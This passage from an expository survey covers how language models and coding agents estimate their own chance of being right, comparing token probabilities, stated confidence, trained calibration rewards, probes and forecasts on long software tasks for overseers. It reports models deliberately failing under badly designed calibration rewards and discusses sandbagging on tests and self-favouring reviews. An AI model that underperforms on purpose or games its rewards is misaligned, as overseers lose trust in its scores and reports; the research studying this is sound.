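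For open questions, the model first wrote an answer. The researchers then showed it the question and the answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "True", which they called P(True). P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples and less so without them, but the examples did less to improve AUROC. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped. But the models tended to find their own answers too plausible, a bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues still found in 2026.

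A model estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know", before it answers a question. The researchers added a small output layer to the model and trained it to predict how often the model's sampled answers to a question would be correct. After training on trivia alone, the model could still distinguish the arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Its probabilities on these new question types were poorly calibrated, though an overseer could correct them by grading some of the answers. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included either a document containing the answer or a useful hint for a math problem, although the training questions included neither.

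### Three ways to measure confidence

P(True) is a token probability. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Pretraining scores these probabilities with the logarithmic rule, a proper scoring rule, so a pure language model has in effect been trained for calibration on trillions of token predictions. When the answer is a single letter, its token probability is easy to interpret. When the answer is a phrase, the probability is split among different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so a low probability may not indicate doubt. P(True) avoids this problem because the model is asked a question with a one-word answer.

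Training a model to be an assistant can distort its token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that their assistant models looked miscalibrated, but that making all the probabilities less extreme by the same rule corrected most of the problem on several tests.

A model can also state its confidence in words, for example by writing "90%" after its answer. This works with commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden. But the model generates the "90%" as text, in the same way as the answer, and the number need not match the token probabilities.

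The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Agreement measures how consistent a model is, but a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares token probabilities with stated confidence on the same questions. On easier benchmarks, the two had similar calibration errors, and the stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated. The worst failures came on hard questions, where the token probabilities were spread over several answers, a sign of uncertainty, but the model still stated high confidence.

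### Stated confidence in 2026

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 in September 2026. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer. In a separate call, it rated the finished answer, a version of P(True) that uses a stated number instead of a token probability. It then answered the question three more times. Of the 99 questions left after the researchers dropped a disputed one, DeepSeek answered 90 correctly and Sonnet 91.

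| Model | Measure | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated with the answer | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated afterward | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement with three more answers | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated with the answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated afterward | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement with three more answers | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

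Always stating the model's success rate would have given a Brier score of 0.08 for DeepSeek and 0.07 for Sonnet, so the confidence given with the answers was clearly informative. DeepSeek's later ratings ranked the answers well but scored worse than the constant forecast because they were too low, averaging 78% for answers that were right 91% of the time. Agreement with the extra answers was the weakest guide to which answers were wrong. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers repeated the mistake.

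These AUROCs are based on so few errors that one more could change them substantially. If DeepSeek had made one more error and been more confident in it than in any correct answer, its AUROC would have dropped from 0.96 to 0.86. Confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. When they asked about the same answers in equivalent ways, such as by requesting the chance of being wrong, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a release threshold of 0.8.

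Grading errors can also make a model look overconfident. The automatic grader initially marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers and 12 of Sonnet's as wrong. One of those answers correctly said that the tennis player Jimmy Connors won eight Grand Slam titles, but the answer key listed ten. Meyer and colleagues rechecked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answer that the grader accepted still counts as correct in their results.

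On harder material, calibration varies by model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six companies, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Almost all of its confidence scores were between 90% and 100%, so an overseer with a 90% threshold would release nearly all of its answers, including the wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used a wider range and was close to calibrated, or mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. Across the six companies, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80%. That figure alone doesn't show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which also depends on how often correct answers scored above 80%.

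Some models are underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester.

A model's confidence seems to separate successes from failures less well on problems near the limit of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.71 for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's in-advance confidence on 87 open conjectures in geometry. The model had picked these conjectures because it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving each one. The next section covers in-advance estimates for longer tasks.

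Small open-weight models are much more overconfident. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three such models answer each question in a set of math problems ten times. The models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5, and they gave high confidence to wrong answers too. One of the three, Qwen3-8B, had an average ECE of 0.34 on eight math benchmarks and 0.47 on eight benchmarks of general reasoning and factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.72 on the math benchmarks and 0.66 on the others.

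### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

Developers improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, an automatic checker grades the answer, and training makes outputs that received high rewards more likely. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so training favors the guess. The reward also doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so it doesn't penalize a model for always claiming to be 95% confident.

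One remedy is to subtract a Brier penalty. If $Z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states confidence $c$, the reward becomes

$$R = Z - (c - Z)^2.$$

A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it reports a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.24 if it reports 0.95. A model that has a chance $p$ of being right and reports $p$ earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. This increases with $p$, so the model also earns more by getting more answers right. An answer with a 10% chance of being right still earns slightly more than zero on average, but only if the model reports low confidence in it.

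*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) connects such rewards to a quiz with a penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, a skipped question earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. With $t$ at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, just as a bad release did for one of the overseers in an earlier section. Stating a confidence of $c$ is equivalent to answering in every quiz with a threshold below $c$ and skipping the others. The reward above is the average score over all thresholds, with each score weighted by $2(1-t)$. After weighting, a wrong answer loses $2t$, so the penalty increases with the threshold.

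If the Brier penalty is too large, a model can score better by failing on purpose, the strategy described in the previous section. When the penalty counts double, a model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being correct has an expected score of $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A model with a 30% chance would lose 0.12 on average by trying, but could get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues observed this strategy in practice.

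They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, with different rewards on four datasets. When they rewarded calibration alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four. With the double penalty, accuracy hardly changed on one set of math problems but collapsed on another. On questions about supplied documents, some of which the researchers had removed, it was 53% on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% for a model trained only to be correct. Some models trained with such faulty rewards ended up giving answers like "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the single penalty, accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained only to be correct. Among the models whose reward gave them no incentive to fail, the one trained only to be correct was the most overconfident.

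All of this training needs graded answers. An overseer can check whether a model's probabilities add up without knowing any outcomes, but Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that scoring a model's confidence requires an outside source of truth. A model trained on the Brier penalty therefore learns about its reliability only on the kinds of questions that somebody can grade.

### Better sorting or lower numbers

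Training could lower ECE just by making a model state lower confidence in every answer, which wouldn't help an overseer decide which answers to check. Wang and colleagues, and Lee and Lee (2026) in *RL-ARC*, each trained Qwen3-8B on math and tested it on math and other subjects. The table adds the Brier score that a constant forecast would have received at the same accuracy.

| Tested on | Training | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast | AUROC |
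|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (Wang and colleagues) | None | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| | Right or wrong | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| | With Brier penalty | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Other subjects (Wang and colleagues) | None | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| | Right or wrong | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| | With Brier penalty | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Math (Lee and Lee) | None | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
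| | Right or wrong | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| | With Brier penalty | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Other subjects (Lee and Lee) | None | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| | Right or wrong | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| | With Brier penalty | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.66 |

On math, training with the Brier penalty improved the model's calibration and also made it better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC, which measures the second ability, rose by 0.10. The Brier score also fell by more than a uniform cut in confidence could achieve. Subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast lowers the Brier score by at most the square of the average overconfidence, which can't be larger than the ECE. The untrained model in the first row had an ECE of 0.34, so subtracting a fixed amount could lower its Brier score by at most 0.12, to 0.21, while training lowered it to 0.14.

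On other subjects, ECE fell by about a third in both studies but AUROC rose by only 0.01 to 0.03, so most of the gain came from lower stated confidence. The trained model was still overconfident, and its Brier scores were worse than those of a constant forecast, although an overseer would need to know the success rate on the new subjects to make that forecast. Right-or-wrong training reduced ECE on math, where accuracy rose, and increased it on the other subjects.

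Lee and Lee also trained an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. Even on math, training almost entirely shifted the model's overall level of confidence. Its ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.22, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, stayed at 0.58.

Wang and colleagues explain why training changes a model's stated confidence more easily than it improves how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the model produces. A model that says 0.9 or 0.95 almost every time rarely says 0.3 about a doubtful answer, so it is rarely rewarded for doing so. They prove that training's push toward any particular number is at most proportional to how often the model already states it. This explanation fits their training run, during which ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. It fits less well with the higher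 AUROC on the math benchmarks afterward, so the obstacle can't be absolute.

To solve this, they first teach the model to use the whole range of confidence. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's grade (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, correct answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, so the average target is still 0.4. They train the model to imitate these targets, using equal numbers of examples from across the range, and then apply reinforcement learning as before.

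On the other subjects, this reduced ECE from 0.31 to 0.18 and the Brier score from 0.31 to 0.23, while AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71. Lee and Lee instead have the model state a separate confidence in its reasoning, and penalize it when that confidence is high and the answer is wrong. In their tests, this also gave a Brier score of 0.23 and an AUROC of 0.69 on the other subjects. Both methods therefore do slightly better than a constant forecast on subjects the model wasn't trained on. An overseer who moves a model to a new field will probably still need a new record there.

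### Another model as the forecaster

Lee and Lee trained an external estimator to predict whether the answers of the right-or-wrong version of Qwen3-8B were correct. On math it reached an AUROC of 0.83, as high as the best self-forecasts in their study. On other subjects it fell to 0.57, compared with 0.60 to 0.69 for the models trained to forecast themselves. The comparison is rough because the self-forecasters were judging different answers, but it raises the question of whether a model's self-forecasts contain any information that an external estimator couldn't supply.

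Kadavath and colleagues tested two models of similar ability that had different training data. Each was better at predicting which questions it could answer itself than which questions the other could answer, but the effect was small.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran a larger test. They trained pairs of models to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. In one version, the predictor saw only the question. In the other, it also saw the answer. These are the AUROCs for the two largest models:

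| Prediction | By Qwen2.5-72B | By Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's correctness, from the question | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama's correctness, from the question | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen's correctness, from question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama's correctness, from question and answer | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better predictor in every row, even for Llama's answers. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen's lead was largest on Llama's. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of the questions correctly and Llama answered 78.3%. A predictor that can produce the right answer can recognize a wrong one, which the model that gave it often judges to be correct.

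Using the question alone, Llama scored 0.031 below Qwen at predicting Qwen's correctness, but only 0.006 below Qwen at predicting Llama's. After adjusting for Qwen's better overall performance, the advantage of self-prediction was about 0.01. It was about the same or smaller in two pairs of smaller models. Advantages this small could be noise in a test of about 3,500 questions, and would matter little to an overseer.

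Without any training, an outside model can judge a model's answers much better than that model can itself. Xiao and colleagues had five small models judge their own and each other's answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. It judged Mistral-7B's answers with an AUROC of 0.84, while Mistral-7B scored 0.63 on those same answers. Qwen3-8B's lowest score was on its own answers.

A record of past answers helped predict correctness more than any self-knowledge did. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, including its own. This general predictor reached an AUROC of 0.85 on Llama3-70B's answers, while Llama's own P(True) reached 0.58. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record (0.87 against 0.84). On Qwen3-32B, which was absent from its training data, it did about as well as a predictor trained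 specifically for that model.

The general predictor transferred less well to new questions than to a new model. When the researchers moved it from MMLU to trivia, it kept an AUROC of 0.90, but its ECE rose to 0.105. Correcting its probabilities with 5% of the trivia record, or about 700 graded answers, brought the ECE down to 0.03. P(IK) showed the same pattern in 2022, when its ranking held up on new material but its probabilities needed correcting.

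### Questions on which models differ

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected that comparisons like these hide self-knowledge. Similar models get mostly the same questions right, so if Llama's internal states predict whether Llama will succeed, they will usually also predict whether Qwen will. An outside predictor can therefore do well without any information specific to Qwen.

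The experiments used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Each probe took the states at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and predicted whether a target model would answer correctly. Some probes used the target's own states, and others used the states of a different model given the same question. The main experiments covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a further test added Qwen3-32B. Three datasets tested factual recall and two tested math.

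On the full datasets, a model's own internal states did not reliably predict its answers better than other models' states did. Gemma-2-9B's states were the best predictor of Gemma's factual answers, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' answers, so Gemma probably just represents questions well.

The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, about a fifth to a quarter of the total. On factual questions, probes on the target's own states now did better in almost every case. With Qwen3-32B among the outside sources, their advantage in AUROC was mostly between 0.015 and 0.034 and was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons. They had no such advantage on math, and the outside probes were often better on the simpler of the two math datasets.

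The advantage on factual questions also grew with depth. The two kinds of probe did equally well in the network's early layers, and the probe of the target's own states began to do better about a quarter to two fifths of the way through. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the signal reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact from memory, which differs from model to model. The difficulty of a math problem depends more on its structure, which any model can detect.

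The test on disputed questions probably exaggerates the advantage of using the target's own states. On these questions the outside model succeeds exactly when the target fails, so any sign of the outside model's own success misleads a probe that is predicting the target's. But a probe can be misled this way only if the outside model's states contain information specific to that model, so the experiment is still fairly good evidence that such information exists, though not that there is much of it. On the disputed trivia questions, the probes for Gemma scored about 0.53 with Gemma's own states and 0.50, which is chance, with outside ones. On all the trivia questions, they scored about 0.75 and 0.73.

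The two studies therefore agree that, on ordinary sets of questions, another model can predict a model's correctness about as well as the model itself can. They differ over whether the model has any advantage once shared difficulty is removed. Xiao and colleagues compared models on MMLU, which mixes factual recall with reasoning, and did not separate the questions on which models differ. They found little self-knowledge, which is compatible with a small advantage on factual questions and none in math.

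An overseer would find the factual advantage hard to use, because nobody knows in advance which questions one model will get right and another wrong. The overseer can see where the models' answers differ, but in some of those cases both are wrong. The advantage was also shown for a probe, which an overseer with access to the hidden states can train without asking the model anything. The model's stated confidence may or may not draw on the same signal. Binder and colleagues found that models could predict their own hypothetical choices better than other models could, but that is a different task from judging whether an answer is true.

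## Experiments on predicting success in long tasks

An agent that repairs software may read files, run commands and rewrite code for 15 minutes or longer. The overseer can ask it for a forecast before, during or after the work. Most experiments on such forecasts use programming tasks because automatic tests can check whether the work succeeded.

### Forecasts before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues started with 1,140 short Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench. They showed each task to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, warned them that overestimating themselves could lead to a very serious mistake, and asked each model to estimate its chance of solving the task in one attempt. Separately, they had the models write the code. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they solved from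 those they failed (AUROC above 0.5).

More capable models were not generally better forecasters. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in overconfidence or AUROC. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve, but most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The newest models in the study, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old.

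These tasks fit into a single reply. *Blind Spots*, from October 2026, covers longer jobs at the command line, such as configuring systems and fixing code repositories. It compares one large open-weight model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model read only the description of a task and stated its chance of success five times. The researchers compared the average of the five numbers with the results of up to 32 real attempts. They used an easier benchmark of 100 tasks and a harder one of 89. The Brier scores below are for the easier benchmark.

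| Model | Overconfidence, easier tasks | Overconfidence, harder tasks | Brier score | Brier score after subtracting the overconfidence | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The study doesn't report AUROC, but the last two columns are a rough substitute. If each model's forecasts are all lowered by its average overconfidence, the three models do about as well as a forecaster who always gives the success rate. Also pulling the forecasts closer together might help somewhat, but there is little sign that they distinguished well between the tasks the models completed and those they failed.

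The three models differ in overconfidence mainly because they differ in ability, since the small models' forecasts weren't much higher than the large one's. On the easier tasks, GLM-5.2 had an average forecast of about 86% and a success rate of 73%, compared with about 77% and 55% for Tmax-9B and about 80% and 42% for Qwen3.5-9B. All three lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but by slightly less than their success rates fell.

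A model's forecast sometimes reflects its own ability. On one task, GLM-5.2 forecast a 96% chance of success and succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once. On another task, both models forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

An agent's success also depends on the software that passes its commands to the computer, and the models made their forecasts without any information about that software. Qwen3.5-9B scored 43% on the easier tasks with one program and 25% with another. If its forecasts stayed the same, switching from the first program to the second would make it 18 points more overconfident. Overseers therefore need a new record when an agent's tools change, as they do when the model is updated.

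### Nine contracts with feedback

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave the models the results of their earlier attempts. Each model played a contractor who was offered nine programming jobs in a row. A correct submission earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. For each job, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier jobs, submissions and results stayed in the conversation, and the researchers instructed the model to treat any failure on an accepted job as evidence of overconfidence. The models got no feedback on whether they would have succeeded at the jobs they declined.

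The researchers built the jobs from 271 tasks that every model could solve and 193 that none could. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of nine solvable or unsolvable jobs, and they used each order once. Half of the jobs at every position were therefore solvable, so a model that accepted everything would earn nothing on average. (They adjusted the set slightly for two models released later.)

By the ninth job, every model still forecast an average chance of success above 50%. A coherent forecaster could do the same, since eight outcomes are not much evidence. For example, a forecaster whose prior is as firm as if it had already seen 16 successes in 20 tasks would start at 80%, and after four successes and four failures it should forecast 20/28, or 71%. Even that forecaster should change its forecast, but the average forecast of OpenAI's GPT 4.1 hardly changed over the nine jobs. Its profit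 stayed around zero, which means that about half of the jobs it accepted failed.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 learned more. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the jobs by the fifth one, and its profit rose, although its AUROC didn't improve. To see how this is possible, note that when half of the jobs are solvable, the expected profit per job is

$$\tfrac12\,(a - b),$$

where $a$ is the share of solvable jobs the model accepts and $b$ is the share of unsolvable ones. A model that accepts everything earns nothing, however well it ranks the jobs. If it becomes more selective and accepts 70% of the solvable jobs and 30% of the others, it earns 20 cents per job with the same ranking. Feedback mostly taught these models where to draw the line, which is also what an overseer does by recalibrating.

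The experiment can't show that a model's choices reflect information specific to its own abilities. Every job was solvable either by all of the models or by none, so a model could have made perfect choices just by estimating how hard the jobs were for models in general.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices matched their stated probabilities. Nearly all of the choices fit a simple rule, which was to accept when the forecast was above a threshold that could depend on the profit so far. At the threshold $t$, a rational contractor is indifferent between accepting and declining, so if $u(w)$ is the value it places on a total profit of $w$,

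$$t\,u(w+1) + (1-t)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

A contractor that cares only about expected profit has a threshold of 50%. One with a threshold of 80% acts as if losing a dollar were four times as bad as gaining one is good. All of the models had similarly cautious utility functions. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their forecasts, and that the problem was in the forecasts.

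The same data could also mean that models discount their own forecasts. A contractor that maximizes profit, and corrects for the fact that its 80% forecasts come true half the time, would also set its threshold at 80%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced its acceptances far more than its forecasts, which fits either loss aversion or this kind of discounting. If discounting is the right explanation, an overseer can learn more by offering a model a bet than by asking it for a percentage.

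Overconfidence may also help overseers concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. To score exactly 50%, a model has to know which questions it can answer. If it really tries on only half of the questions, expecting to get them all right, but gets 70% of them right, it scores 35%. Barkan and colleagues expect current errors in self-prediction to make such a model miss its target by a noticeable margin.

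### Estimates while the work is under way

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's forecasts to improve as it got to know a task. Their third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, each of which runs a command or some code. After every call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the agent that they were evaluating its estimates and not its repairs, but they also asked it to try its best.

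The experiment covered ten versions of OpenAI and Claude models, some of which used step-by-step reasoning. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. The final estimates had a significantly higher AUROC than the first ones for only four of the ten versions, all OpenAI models. Forecasts from the models that used step-by-step reasoning were no better than those from the other models, and sometimes worse.

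With the Sonnet models, AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, which improved the ranking. It rose more slowly on the tasks they would fail, but kept rising until the gap had narrowed enough to undo the improvement. An overseer who wanted to stop attempts that were going to fail would have done better to use the early estimates than the late ones. Several Sonnet models ranked their attempts much better again when they reflected on what they had submitted.

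Kaddour and colleagues used newer models and harder tasks, drawing 100 at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines of code across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%. The forecasts came from separate agents built on the same model as the agent doing the work. These agents could read files but not change them, which kept them from seeing test results. The table gives their estimates from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the work.

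| Model | Success rate | Average estimates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

In this study, confidence fell as the work went on, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence had risen. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but one plausible reason is that an observer looking at unfinished work made these estimates, rather than the agent doing the work.

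The growing doubt was almost useless for telling which attempts would succeed. Average confidence fell by nearly the same amount on attempts that would succeed as on those that would fail, and the two averages stayed within five points of each other. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence even fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). Its average estimate fell from 37% to 17% in the second half of the work, so at some point it must have passed the true success rate of 27%. An overseer who asked at that point would have found no overconfidence on average, even though the forecasts ranked the attempts barely better than chance.

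### Reviewing finished work

Kaddour and colleagues compared three more ways of asking for an estimate of the chance of success. One agent read the software project and gave its estimate before any work began. Another gave its estimate after reviewing the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). A third also reviewed the patch, but was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Forecast | Average estimate | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
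|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35% succeed) | Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | Review | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | Bug hunt | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22% succeed) | Before the work | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | Review | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | Bug hunt | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27% succeed) | Before the work | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
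| | Review | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | Bug hunt | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Always forecasting a model's overall success rate would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the three models, better than any in the table. The AUROCs are low, from 0.51 to 0.64, and very uncertain. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for the forecast before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 for the review. Because there were so few successes, only 22 for Gemini, the data can't exclude either pure chance or a moderately useful forecast.

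All three models ranked the tasks a little better before the work than after reviewing the result, though none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task involved adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, the agent gave itself a 45% chance of success because it would have to know the exact name of an internal setting without being able to look it up. The reviewer saw a patch that used a name for the setting, found the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

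*Blind Spots* contains a more extreme example. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance of succeeding at one task and succeeded once in 32 attempts, but it later rated 31 of the 32 as successes.

### New information or lower numbers

Looking for bugs made every model's reviews less overconfident. It can help by uncovering specific faults, as it did with a patch that added a missing identifier to a library catalog's search. The ordinary reviewer thought the small change looked right and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug hunter followed the code further, noticed that a later step would drop the identifier from the output, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. Bug hunts cost 52 cents on average, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review.

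But calibration could have improved only because the estimates were lower, as it could after training on single answers. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured the drop in estimates separately for good and bad patches. A reviewer that finds real faults should lower its estimates more on the bad ones.

| Model | Drop on good patches | Drop on bad patches | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
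| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

The bug hunt shifted GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts uniformly. It seems to have added some information to the other two models' forecasts, although neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

An overseer can get a uniform shift without the bug hunt by recalibrating the model's forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated probabilities to observed outcomes, to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. They probably fitted the curve to the same tasks they tested it on, because they describe no separate test set and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually score about 0.04 on 100 new tasks by chance. An overseer should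 therefore expect a higher ECE on new work.

Even if the calibration were perfect, the forecasts would barely distinguish good patches from bad ones. The curve preserves the order of the forecasts, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Suppose the reviewer's scores for good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width. Then with an AUROC of 0.58 and a success rate of 35%, about 95% of the calibrated forecasts lie between 23% and 48%, and their Brier score is only about 0.004 better than that of always forecasting 35%.

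The overseer in the earlier example, who earns 1 point for releasing good work and loses 2 for releasing bad work, needs a forecast above two thirds to release a patch without review. Almost none of the calibrated forecasts are that high, so the overseer sends every patch to review, just as with a constant forecast. Recalibration has prevented large losses, since many of the original forecasts were above the threshold, but it hasn't saved the overseer any work. If the AUROC were 0.90, the same overseer could release 57% of the good patches without review, along with only 5% of the bad ones.

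So an overseer who has a record should choose the forecasting method that best separates successes from failures, and fix its calibration afterward. That method can be the one with the worst calibration. For both GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, taking the higher of the estimates from before and after the work gave the worst calibration of any method Kaddour and colleagues tried. It also separated successes from failures best, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.65, though these scores are partly due to luck because they are the highest of several methods tested on 100 tasks.

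Asking other companies' models for a second opinion didn't solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three models gave forecasts on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those. With the bug hunt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Do models favor their own work?

A model may rate its own patches too highly when it reviews them. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review their own and each other's patches. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT's patches were in fact better on the full set of 100 tasks. Both were also overconfident about the other model's patches, so self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

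Other experiments do find a bias. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models prefer their own judgments, and those of related models, even after researchers account for quality. The cause is less clear, because a model may simply write in a style that it rates highly no matter who wrote the text.

A stronger model can judge a weaker model's attempts better than the weaker model can. In *Blind Spots*, models picked the most promising of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each of the easier tasks. A random pick succeeded 42% of the time, and a perfect judge's picks would have succeeded 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's picks succeeded 54% of the time and GLM-5.2's 65%. GLM-5.2's greater ability outweighed any inside knowledge Qwen3.5-9B may have had of its own attempts.

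*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, reports tests of six newer models, including the two in the title, on less tidy tasks from the organization's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

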